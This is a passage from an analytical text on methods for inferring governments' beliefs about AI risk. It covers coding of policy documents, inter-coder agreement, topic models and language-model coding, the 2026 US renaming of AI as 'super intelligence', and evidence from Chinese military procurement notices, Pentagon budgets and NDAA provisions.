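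Leaders could fear loss of control under either reading. That fear would predict mandatory tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, and probably limits on publishing the weights of the strongest models, since nobody can recall a model that anyone may download. Such limits would slow the adoption that the AI+ plan is meant to achieve, so imposing them would be much stronger evidence of the leadership's fears than another appearance of *anquan* in a Party document.

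## Counting, coding and interpreting many texts at once

A researcher can read one Politburo speech or Pentagon memorandum closely enough to notice a single odd word, but nobody can read the strategies of 80 countries that closely. Researchers instead code them, which means assigning passages to defined categories to count and compare them. Coding is easier for other people to check than one reader's impressions, because researchers have to write down their categories and the rules for using them. It still requires a lot of judgement, most of it before the counting starts.

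### From texts to categories

The choice of texts may largely determine whether a study finds that governments worry more about falling behind in AI or about losing control of it. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues studied 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and stated their selection criteria. Each document had to feature AI in its title or summary, deal with AI policy in general rather than a single sector, stand on its own, and address policy and governance, which ruled out ethics guidelines. These criteria suited their question of how policy writers propose to govern AI, but excluding single-sector documents would presumably rule out any defence strategy. The 49 documents also include reports by think tanks and consultancies, so it would be a mistake to cite the results as the views of states.

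Language also limits which texts a study can cover. CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024) is a German study of 19 strategies from 12 countries. It leaves out China, the country many readers would most want to know about, because the team needed texts in English or another language its members could code.

The researcher then divides the texts into sentences or paragraphs for coding. A sentence can be coded more precisely but loses its context, while a paragraph may contain several ideas. Even a single sentence can name two dangers. Hegseth, for example, weighs the risk of moving too slowly against "imperfect alignment". It is usually better to let coders give a passage several labels, since with only one they would have to leave out one of these dangers.

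Categories can come from theory, from reading the texts, or from both. The CNTR team began with a predefined list of technologies and revised it over several rounds of test coding, ending with 18 categories and 159 subcategories. A good codebook gives each category a definition, a clear example and a near miss that should be excluded. For "loss of control", the near miss might be Xi's wish for "controllable" hardware and software, which is about foreign suppliers.

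Coders practise on texts outside the sample, compare their results and revise the rules where they disagree. Then they code the sampled texts separately. Hiding country names where possible helps, because a coder who already thinks one government is reckless may find recklessness in a sentence that would look harmless from another.

### Measuring agreement

Two coders will agree on some passages by luck, particularly when there are only two labels. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

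κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a made-up example, two coders decide whether each of 100 passages describes a risk.

| | Second coder: risk | Second coder: not risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: risk | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First coder: not risk | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 75 of 100 passages, so observed agreement is 0.75. If they had assigned labels at random but at the same rates, both would have chosen "risk" with probability 0.55 × 0.50, or 0.275, and both would have rejected it with probability 0.45 × 0.50, or 0.225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and κ is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.50, which means the coders achieved half of the possible improvement over chance.

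Conventions differ, but many researchers want a κ of about 0.8 and distrust conclusions based on values much below 0.67. Coders would normally revisit the codebook after a result of 0.50. The 25 disputed passages are then the most useful to read, since they may show, for example, that the first coder counted missed economic opportunities as risks and the second did not.

Kappa matters even more for rare categories, and in most government documents loss of control is rare. Suppose both coders find it in the same 2 passages out of 100, each finds it in 3 more that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 92. They agree on 94% of passages, but because each used the label for only 5, chance agreement is 0.905 and κ is only about 0.37. Nearly all their agreement is about passages where loss of control is absent, and they agree on only 2 of the 8 passages where at least one of them found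 it.

A high κ shows that the coders apply the rules in the same way, but the rules can still be wrong. Two people trained to label every use of "controllable" as fear of AI escaping human control would agree perfectly, and both would misread Xi. Some codes are published before a second person has checked them. In AGORA, the database of AI laws, the page for the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), Biden's main order on AI, has tags for nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies. The page carries a notice that a second editor has yet to review them. The tags are useful for finding documents, but a researcher would need to check them before counting them.

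### Shares and counts

The ranking of countries can depend on whether coded mentions are compared as counts or as shares of each document's total. In the CNTR study, about 38% of the coded mentions in Belgium's strategy concern computing, a category that seems to include AI, against 16% in South Korea's. But the published percentages are consistent with totals of 29 mentions for Belgium and 79 for South Korea, which would mean 11 mentions of computing in the Belgian text and 13 in the Korean one.

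Both measures are valid. The share measures how a government divides its attention among technologies, while the count also depends on how much it wrote about technology overall. When the total is 29, each mention accounts for about three and a half percentage points. If a coder had moved one Belgian mention from space technology to medicine, the two categories would have tied.

The category can also mislead. The most frequent subcategory in the Belgian text was offensive cyber tools, which appeared both as a threat and as something to acquire, so the 38% is weak evidence of Belgian views of AI. The CNTR team was also somewhat surprised that AI played a minor part in the military aims of France's strategies. As with the American National Defense Strategy, brief coverage may only mean that officials deal with AI in another document.

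### Topic models

Hand coding is slow, so researchers often give part of the work to software. Topic modelling doesn't need categories in advance. In its most common form, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each document is a mixture of topics and each topic is a list of words with probabilities. The probability of finding word *w* in document *d* is a sum over all the topics:

P(w | d) = Σ P(w | topic) × P(topic | d)

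If a strategy is 70% topic A and 30% topic B, and "ethics" makes up 4% of the words in A and 1% of those in B, about 3.1% of the words in the strategy should be "ethics". The software works backwards from the words, searching for topics and mixtures that would make those words probable. The researcher usually chooses the number of topics, and names each one based on its most common words.

LDA ignores word order, which is a serious weakness when studying attitudes to risk. It treats "AI will not escape human control" and "Humans will not escape AI control" as almost the same sentence. A topic model can show that a strategy devotes space to control, but not whether its drafters were worried.

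Researchers can validate a topic model by rerunning it with a different number of topics and different random starting points, then checking whether the same topics reappear. They should also read the documents that score highest on each topic. They can also show people a topic's most common words mixed with one word that doesn't belong. If people can't pick out that word, the topic probably isn't coherent enough to name.

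### Coding with language models

A researcher can give a large language model the definitions from a codebook and a passage, and the model returns a label. It copes with negation and dozens of languages, and it can code in hours a collection that would take human coders months. But it may make the same mistake thousands of times, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Suppose 2% of the passages in a collection express a fear of loss of control, and a model finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 1.8% plus 4.9% of all passages, or 6.7%, so the fear will look more than three times as common as it is. Only about 27% of the flagged passages will be real cases. Yet the model's overall accuracy will be almost 95%, which many researchers would consider good.

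Now suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of passages in a second country, perhaps because the translations are clumsier. If the true figure is still 2%, the model will flag the fear in 11.6% of passages, and the second government will look nearly twice as worried as the first. Researchers can correct for such errors if they know the rates, but to learn them they need people to code a sample from each country and language. This sample should not include passages they used while writing the instructions, because the instructions may work better on those passages than on new ones.

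Asking the model the same question twice doesn't replace this check, since the model can give the same wrong answer both times. A model may also recognise a famous text. Biden's 2023 order attracted so much commentary that a model could label a passage based on what people wrote about the order rather than the passage itself. Researchers can test for this with little effort by changing names and dates in a few passages and seeing whether the labels change. They should also record which version of the model they used, because companies withdraw old versions and nobody can then repeat the work.

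### Maps of national AI strategies

In one comparison, researchers collected 41 national AI strategies, dropped seven they couldn't find in English and three that covered more than AI, and coded the remaining 31 by hand. They found 13 functions governments said they would perform, such as funding research, regulating, supporting companies and building digital infrastructure. Every strategy dealt with education and skills, but only eight dealt with national security. Britain's covered 11 of the functions, more than any other.

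The researchers then grouped the functions into three roles for the state: developing AI, controlling it and promoting it. They also ran LDA with three topics, which matched the three roles fairly well, though the match is less impressive if they chose the number of topics to fit the roles. Combining the two methods, they placed East Asian and post-Soviet countries mainly under development and EU countries under control. They placed the United States, Britain and Ireland under promotion, with private companies in the lead.

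This is close to the familiar story in which America innovates, Europe regulates and China directs, but Antoine and Chalmers found much less support for that story in *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review. They scored the latest AI strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Software then sorted the countries into four clusters.

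| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Sweden, Bangladesh, Brazil |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, India, Japan, Estonia, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

In the second study, the EU is split across all four clusters, and China is grouped with Japan and Estonia, which are not generally considered its followers. Still, the two studies agree more than they first appear to. Both place the United States close to Britain and Ireland, and China's group in the second study fits the first study's grouping of East Asian and post-Soviet countries. They disagree most about Europe. Some of this disagreement may come from the later date of the second set of strategies,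 and some from the categories, since a study with a heading called "control" will sort countries differently from one with separate headings for ethics and climate.

Clustering software will always produce clusters, even from countries spread evenly across the map, so it would help to know whether Sweden stays grouped with Bangladesh when the number of clusters changes from four to five. The article also gives no figure for how often human readers agreed with the scores.

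Antoine and Chalmers acknowledged a bigger problem, which is that their result for the United States depended on which document they used. They chose the AI Action Plan of 2025, but the legislative recommendations that the same administration issued in March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map. A claim on this basis that "the United States prioritises growth" therefore describes only the 2025 plan.

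Counting themes also leaves out what governments say about them. Two strategies can both discuss job losses, but one government may blame foreign technology companies and the other its own schools. Zhumadilov's method in *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* is meant to capture such differences. It uses the political scientist Robert Entman's idea of a frame, which combines a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Language models extract these frames from the strategies of 86 countries, published between 2017 and 2026, and people check the results. Each strategy then gets a score for how much it emphasises each frame.

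According to Zhumadilov's preliminary results, most strategies combine several frames, and building capacity is the most common emphasis. Worries about sovereignty and dependence on foreigners are concentrated in poorer countries and middle powers. This pattern is more informative than the emphasis on capacity, since a national AI strategy is almost by definition a plan to build capacity, whatever its drafters fear. The study also relates the scores to income, region, type of government and AI capacity, but any such comparison has to allow for strategies that share templates.

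### What readers are asked to accept

Other researchers do little or no counting. They study what a text leads its readers to accept, often without argument. For instance, readers of a strategy about "the AI race" may start debating how to win before anyone has shown that there is a race.

For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) read 22 strategies from the European Economic Area. They found that drafters attach social values to AI, tie it to national identity and everyday life, and contrast fear with hope to make action seem urgent. They also observed three committees drafting AI strategies over six months and interviewed three people. They concluded that the drafters chose their rhetoric deliberately and were writing for the public as well as for other officials.

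If drafters use fear in a strategy to win support for a programme, an alarming paragraph in it is weaker evidence that they are afraid. Bucher and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure what readers felt, so their study is evidence of how drafters try to persuade people, but not of whether they succeed.

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024), published in *Cooperation and Conflict*, offers a more ambitious interpretation of American, Chinese and EU documents on AI. Earlier scholars had mostly stressed the differences between these governments, but Schmid and colleagues found that all three describe AI as a tool for solving problems and as a military capability, and present its risks as manageable. The drafters promise reliability, explainability and human control. The researchers trace these ideas to research on how people use computers, and argue that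 the promises build the trust people need before they will adopt the technology.

They also argue that the promises reassure governments themselves. International relations scholars call a state's confidence in its own identity "ontological security", as distinct from its physical survival. On this account, a government facing an uncertain technology publishes a strategy partly to keep seeing itself as the protector of its people. That could explain why some strategies have such vague aims. Schmid and colleagues saw common ground in the three governments' shared understanding of AI, but that understanding includes the belief that AI is useful in war, so it could as easily encourage rivalry as help settle it.

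### Threats and risks

Securitization means presenting an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) used 30 codes to look for it in 25 American texts. The texts come from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and the New York Times, so the totals don't describe the government alone.

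They distinguished two ways of talking about danger. In threat language there is an adversary, the matter is urgent and normal rules may have to give way. In risk language the harm is diffuse and may never happen, and the remedy is regulation and monitoring. Some of the counts support this distinction:

| Code | Occurs with "risk" | Occurs with "threat" | Occurs with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
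| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

"Risk" appears about three times as often as "threat" across the collection, so it would tend to appear more often alongside almost any term. Even so, it appears with "regulation" more than nine times as often as "threat" does, but with "militarization" only about two and a half times as often. Adversaries come up 18 times in connection with militarization and once with regulation.

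The language of the government texts seemed to depend on which body wrote them. Biden's 2023 order mostly used the language of risk, while a 2024 State Department text treated AI as ordinary politics and described it as neither a threat nor a risk. The technical groups more often described AI as a danger to all of humanity. Such a danger calls for cooperation between countries, whereas a danger from a rival country makes cooperation harder. This distinction roughly matches the one between falling behind and losing control.

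The paper concludes that managing risks leads to more sustainable and cooperative policy than naming threats. That may well be true, but coding documents cannot establish it. Someone would have to study what happened after governments tried each approach.

### How a second reader could object

A second reader can test interpretive findings in several ways, even if the researchers never calculate κ, a measure of agreement between coders. Without κ, a low score can't count against the findings, and a sceptic may feel that the researchers could have found their theme in any text.

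Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They included texts that didn't fit a single view, but the search still favoured documents about danger. Their study can therefore show how American officials talk about danger, but not how often they do so. Another researcher could draw a random sample of everything the State Department published about AI and count how many texts mention no threat or risk.

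Another check is to look for a more ordinary explanation that predicts the same words. A ministry that publishes a plan for managing AI has to imply that AI is manageable, whether or not anyone there is anxious about the state's identity. Texts whose writers had less to gain from sounding confident would help distinguish this explanation from the one Schmid and colleagues give. The Chinese standards committee's statement that it could not rule out AI seeking power does not fit their explanation well, although the committee's document is still a framework for managing risk.

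The second reader can also go back to the original language, or ask the original researchers which passage would have counted against their interpretation. It is a bad sign if they can't name one. Counting can also help. Fresh readers could sort unlabelled passages into threat language and risk language, and if they agreed little more often than chance would predict (a κ near zero), the distinction would come mainly from the people who proposed it rather than from the documents.

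### When the name changes

The American renaming of AI is a good test of all these methods, because we know when the words changed and who ordered it. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that US documents would use "super intelligence" from then on. Lee (2026) reported in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* that a State Department official emailed staff the same day, telling them to change every reference in their documents and positions. The next day, American representatives said "SI" at a Security Council meeting on AI, according to Digi.no's *Amerikanske diplomater har fått ordre om å si SI*.

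The White House's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), extended the change in wording to the whole executive branch. In October, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) described a cable that applied the change to emails, speeches, websites and job titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

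Simple keyword counts can mislead when the government changes its term for AI. Imagine that federal agencies publish 100 web pages about AI in August, all using the old term, and that two of them also discuss superintelligence in the technical sense. In November, with nothing changed except the name, they publish another 100 pages, of which 60 use only the new term, 30 use both and 10 use only the old one. A count of pages with "AI" falls from 100 to 40, which wrongly suggests that officials have lost interest. A count of pages with either form of "superintelligence" rises from 2 to 90, which wrongly suggests that they have begun to expect machines beyond human ability.

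Searching for both terms solves only part of the problem. "SI" also stands for the international system of units, and a case-insensitive search will match "Si", the chemical symbol for silicon, which is common in documents about chips. Federal writers are supposed to use two capitalised words, while most people in the industry write "superintelligence", so a search for one spelling misses the other.

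A document's date doesn't reliably show which term it uses. According to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Plan To Ban 'Artificial Intelligence' Term In Federal Documents* (2026), agencies did not have to rewrite existing contracts, regulations or archives. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a supply-chain initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" (SI) and then uses "AI" four times. An Energy Department announcement of SI awards uses "AI" in its descriptions of six of the 12 Office of Science projects it lists.

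Trained classifiers can fail less visibly. A classifier trained on older texts may have learned to associate "superintelligence" with extinction, and could then classify a notice about a children's SI competition as loss of control. Another, trained to collect policy documents by looking for "artificial intelligence", would miss many federal texts without any warning. A language model trained before September 2026 cannot account for the order unless the researcher explains it in the instructions.

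Researchers can replace both terms with a neutral placeholder before coding, and have people code a new sample of federal texts from after the change. They also need to keep the original wording, because the placeholder would erase real discussions of superintelligence. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in December 2026, for example, he was not asking Congress to ban AI in general. Researchers also need to search for descriptions such as "smarter than humans", because federal officials who want to warn about such machines have to describe them now that the usual word for them means any AI.

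The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so it could hardly be evidence of new beliefs about the technology. Trump had used the same definition in his order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, which probably includes ordinary spam filters.

Officials also have to write "SI" whatever they expect of the technology, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the term is almost no evidence of their expectations. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy", which gives officials another reason to comply. If anything, counts of "SI" measure obedience. If an agency still wrote "AI" a year later, that would reflect its relations with the White House or a website that is rarely updated.

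The text of the order is slightly better evidence than the name. Trump uses it to praise current systems for doing far more than imitating human intelligence, which shows what he wants Americans to think of them and perhaps what he thinks himself. In December he said that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it. A researcher could reasonably code that remark as mild concern, and it would have meant the same under the old name.

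Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, did treat the name as evidence. *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports him saying that the change fitted an American strategy of strengthening technological dominance. He may be right about the strategy, but the new name wasn't needed to identify it, because the order of January 2025 had already declared it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

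The meaning of "SI" may still change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If the government adopts one that covers only the most capable systems, "SI" will have a narrower meaning in later federal documents than in those from the autumn of 2026. Congressman Ted Lieu doubted that Congress would adopt the term, except for models at or near the technical standard of superintelligence. A count that combined congressional and executive documents would then mix two different meanings of "SI".

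## Contracts, budgets and laws as a check on words

The Pentagon's AI office changed its name in November 2026 but kept buying the same things. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the department said that its mission had not changed and that existing programmes and solicitations would continue. A researcher following the office that month would have seen much less change in its contracts than in its vocabulary.

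Purchases are also harder to dismiss as empty words than strategies are, because a ministry can't spend the same money on both testing and drones. Laws and signed contracts bind officials even if they later change their minds. Procurement notices also tend to be more specific than texts written partly for foreign governments, because an officer who publishes a vague request for a sonar system will probably get a poor one.

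Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) argued in *Harnessed Lightning* that a military willing to spend limited money on a product clearly considers it useful. "Clearly" is a little strong, because offices also buy things they don't need in order to use up a budget before it expires.

### What Chinese units asked suppliers for

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET researchers Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. In a request for proposals, a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The researchers also counted requests for quotations and advance notices of units' planned purchases.

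The researchers selected the notices from a larger collection using a list of Chinese keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which classified each one using a fixed definition of "AI-related". The definition is broad enough to include data labelling and hardware that may incorporate AI. The model then translated each notice and extracted its details. The researchers read a large subset themselves and checked the translations they used against the Chinese.

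Probasco and colleagues described where requests seemed concentrated rather than sorting the notices into categories and counting them, because some notices were too short to classify and others combined several tasks. They left most requests about robots, autonomous vehicles, chips, satellites and training for later reports.

| Area | Some of the requests |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Predict unrest and political tension from news and social media; control more than 80 aircraft at once |
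| Targeting | Find and track ships, submarines, satellites and camouflaged soldiers; assess damage after a strike |
| Undersea sensing | Identify objects by sonar; predict the water temperatures that affect sonar |
| Psychological operations | Make deepfakes from a library of material in at least ten languages; detect other people's deepfakes |
| Surveillance | Recognise masked faces; recover deleted data from phones; screen the online activity of thousands of people |
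| Cyber operations | Lure intruders into traps and trace them; test the strength of encryption |

Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished weapons. Many requests concerned American strengths, particularly submarines and satellites. This fits the fear of falling behind found throughout the Chinese journal articles, and the requests are better evidence of that fear than the articles because they involved spending money.

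However, the researchers' rules may partly explain the impression that the military is applying AI to everything. They included space and cyber notices when they couldn't tell whether an "algorithm" involved AI, and they assumed a military or security purpose for maritime requests that could equally have been for research or safe navigation. They also noted that 目标检测, which appears in several titles, can mean either "target detection" or "object detection".

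The requests for systems that predict political events are relevant to the risk of unintended escalation. Probasco and colleagues warned that if Chinese commanders come to rely on such systems, American diplomats may have to rethink how they send signals in a crisis. Units requested these systems even though some Chinese specialists had written that AI could start or widen a war. The buyers may still have cared about the danger, since an officer could believe that better forecasts prevent miscalculation.

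### What they bought

Contract awards come closer to showing what units received. Fedasiuk and colleagues, also at CSET, studied awards from April to November 2020. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou studied a later set in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) to learn who supplies the PLA.

| Study | Notices | Period | How the researchers sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 343 contracts | April–November 2020 | By use, in seven categories and "other" |
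| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 contract awards | January 2023–December 2024 | By type of supplier |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests | January 2023–December 2024 | Described without counts |

For the 2020 study, the researchers searched the names of 18,354 public contracts for 14 terms such as "intelligent" and "unmanned". They found 523 matches and discarded 180 that had little to do with AI, such as military education contracts that matched "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9% of the public contracts. Of these, 121 concerned autonomous vehicles, 63 intelligence and surveillance, 38 maintenance and logistics, 29 information and electronic warfare, 22 simulation and training, 15 command and control, and 14 target recognition.

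The small share of public contracts for command is surprising, given how much PLA writers expect from AI there. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought the most important command projects were probably secret. If they are right, a small share of public contracts could mean either that the PLA gives an area low priority or that it is keeping important projects there secret.

The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. Most of the others came from state-owned defence companies, military academies and research institutes. One aerospace group, CASC, accounted for 82 of the 343 AI contracts. A contract that looks like a military decision may therefore be a company's purchase of a component.

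Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, although the AI contracts that listed a price totalled only about $49 million over eight months. The estimate is 1.9% of the roughly $86 billion that the PLA spends on equipment, so they appear to have assumed that AI's share of spending equals its share of contracts. They called the estimate a floor because the most expensive projects are likely to be secret. But the public AI contracts averaged only $240,000, and if other equipment contracts were larger, the method would overstate spending on AI through public contracts.

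The two studies of awards can't safely be compared to measure growth in Chinese purchases of AI, because McFaul and colleagues used hundreds of search terms where the earlier team had used 14, and covered a different mix of buyers. The earlier team counted 343 awards in eight months of 2020, and McFaul and colleagues counted 1,249 in eight months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues' own data give a fairer comparison. Awards rose 20%, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although their report gives the rise as 16%. Part of that rise could reflect units publishing more of what they bought.

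The gap between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards doesn't mean that most requests came to nothing, because one purchase can produce several notices before anyone signs a contract, some award notices are secret, and a batch from early 2023 is missing.

### Safety purchases in the Chinese notices

None of the three studies has a category for testing, reliability or human oversight, but each includes some related purchases. In 2020 the Academy of Military Sciences bought an automated platform for testing code, which Fedasiuk and colleagues counted under maintenance and logistics. CASC ordered two sets of automatic test equipment at $800,000 each, but these were for testing satellites, not AI. McFaul and colleagues listed "test and evaluation technologies" among the purchases they counted as AI-related, without giving a number.

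The later requests also contain performance standards. One buyer wanted cameras that make fewer than one erroneous capture in 10 million, and another wanted three benchmark datasets along with its deepfake detectors. These are precautions against malfunction, and none of the purchases described in the three studies was meant to stop an AI system from resisting its operators.

On human oversight, the few command contracts with enough detail to judge seemed designed to support human decisions rather than replace them. CSET's search terms for the later studies include "human in the loop", "explainability" and "strong AI", but CSET did not publish how many notices each term found. Publishing those counts would be one of the easiest ways to add to this evidence.

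The apparent lack of safety purchases is weak evidence that the PLA doesn't worry about AI failing, because the search rules may have removed some of these purchases. The rules marked a title as unrelated to AI if it contained "monitoring" or 安全系统, which CSET translates as "safety system" but which can also mean "security system". A person reviewed the notice if the language model disagreed with the rules, so some of these purchases may have stayed in the results, but probably not all.

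More importantly, many precautions never produce a purchase notice. Engineers at a military test range are already on the payroll, suppliers include testing in their price, and an order that an officer must approve every strike costs almost nothing. A PLA that was worried about AI risk might therefore publish much the same notices as one that wasn't, which would put the likelihood ratio of these notices close to 1.

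In the 2020 collection, about 12% of contract awards were confidential or secret, compared with about 52% of the notices that set out a unit's requirements. Requirements notices are where an officer would be most likely to write that operators must be able to override a system, so the public record is least complete where a fear of losing control would probably appear.

What the PLA publishes can also change. The requests from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online, and because they are sensitive, Probasco and colleagues quoted them without identifying individual notices. Other researchers can send the team questions but can't check its readings independently. CSET did put the raw data on awards online for the 2020 study. If fewer Chinese notices mention AI in 2027, a researcher would have to check that the publication rules hadn't changed before concluding that the PLA had lost interest.

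### American budget requests

The United States publishes much more about its spending, but a budget request is not approved spending. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this included $54.6 billion for the DAWG, a little-known group working on drones and autonomy that had received $225.9 million the year before.

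However, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of that was in the base budget. The rest was presumably part of the $350 billion that the department requested as mandatory funding, which Congress provides outside the annual spending bills. The $1 billion may be the better measure of what officials were counting on, and it would still have more than quadrupled the group's money.

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". These totals may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

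The overview divides the whole $350 billion among eight headings, and none of them is for testing or assurance. The department may still have planned to spend money on both, because testing is part of most weapons programmes, and the DAWG's job includes testing and evaluating drones. Budget labels are also generally imprecise. One official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the department can buy items with research money, so funds labelled "research" may not all pay for research.

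A small safety budget might also mean that companies do the safety testing. The Pentagon increasingly uses commercial models, which their developers test at their own expense before release, so the department could save a good deal of money without becoming less careful. But a company that has tested whether its model helps the public build a bomb has not necessarily tested how the model behaves when an enemy jams its data. To find out who does the second kind of test, a researcher would need each contract's clauses on acceptance tests and access to results, which are harder to obtain than budget totals.

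### Testers and vacancies

Staff numbers are less ambiguous than budget labels. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons are ready for use. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he wanted to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and expected to save $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered.

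*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, examined how job cuts had affected the office that oversees weapons testing. That office had 173 weapons programmes on its list in 2025. The remaining staff had taken on more of them, some in fields they didn't know, and told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with undocumented faults. The staff had a motive to complain, because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but GAO also concluded that the cuts limited how closely the office could oversee testing.

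Saving money is very unlikely to have been the main purpose. The requests in the Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* add up to $961.6 billion for that year, and $300 million is about 0.03% of that. Hegseth more likely thought that the office slowed programmes down or duplicated tests that the services already ran. The order came seven months before the memorandum in which he listed testing among the areas with "blockers" to remove, so he had already acted on that view when he issued it. But the office oversees ships and missiles as well as software, so cutting it is not evidence about AI in particular.

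Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported GAO's finding that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Vacancies can result from a hiring freeze or from salaries that can't compete with those at AI companies, but a department that requests billions for autonomy could probably have filled the other seven posts if its leaders had made it a priority.

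None of this shows whether Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which prioritized research on steerable and controllable AI, changed any spending, because the Pentagon had published its budget request two months earlier. The request for fiscal year 2028 will be the first that officials could write after the memorandum was issued.

### Duties that Congress imposed

The defence act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, found that many of them push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while others require it to write standards for using AI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) is one of those requiring standards. It creates an assessment team that has until 2028 to evaluate the Pentagon's major AI systems and must then brief Congress.

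A legal duty isn't necessarily the government's own idea, however. ARI, an advocacy group, says it helped keep section 1533 in the final act. Legislators still had to agree, so the section is evidence that enough of them accepted the case for testing, but very little evidence that the Pentagon did.

Section 1535, which creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, is the provision most directly concerned with AGI. According to the text in AGORA, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The second-ranking officers of the services and several under secretaries also sit on it. The law gives them six tasks:

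- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from new kinds of model to chips that imitate the brain
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- analyse what advanced AI would do to the department's networks and its future commanders
- develop a strategy for oversight, with an estimate of the money and people it needs
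- prepare defences against adversaries' use of advanced AI

The fifth task is the closest the act comes to addressing loss of control. The strategy must cover "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical or other means, and set out guardrails that keep human decision-making in place "to the extent practical", a qualification that gives the committee a lot of discretion. The section does not order the Pentagon to build AGI, which the U.S.-China commission had proposed in 2024, and it provides no money.

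The secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and its members must meet at least every three months. If they followed the law, they had met at least twice by December. No public account of those meetings seems to have appeared, but this is almost no evidence of neglect, because the law doesn't require them to publish anything until the report due on 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must then release the unclassified part, though the rest may go in a secret annex. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

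When the report arrives, its estimate of the money and staff needed for oversight will be more useful than its general statements about risk, because anyone can compare the estimate with the next budget. The report's length and polish may mean very little. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of reports Congress requires from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, and that officials now use AI to draft them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose post gives him a seat on the steering committee, said that a report that once would have taken 200 hours of staff time could take five.

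## What governments say to each other in public

Diplomatic statements are usually weaker evidence of what a government believes than its purchases are. A president can tell a rival that AI worries him, or that it doesn't, without spending anything, while the Pentagon has to pay for what it puts in a contract. Journalists and researchers still quote diplomatic statements heavily because they are short and come from national leaders.

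### Cheap talk and costly signals

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for lying, can convey something true if the speaker and listener want partly the same things, and that it conveys less as their interests move apart. Two governments that both want to avoid an accidental war have some reason to believe each other about how to avoid one, but much less about who is ahead in AI.

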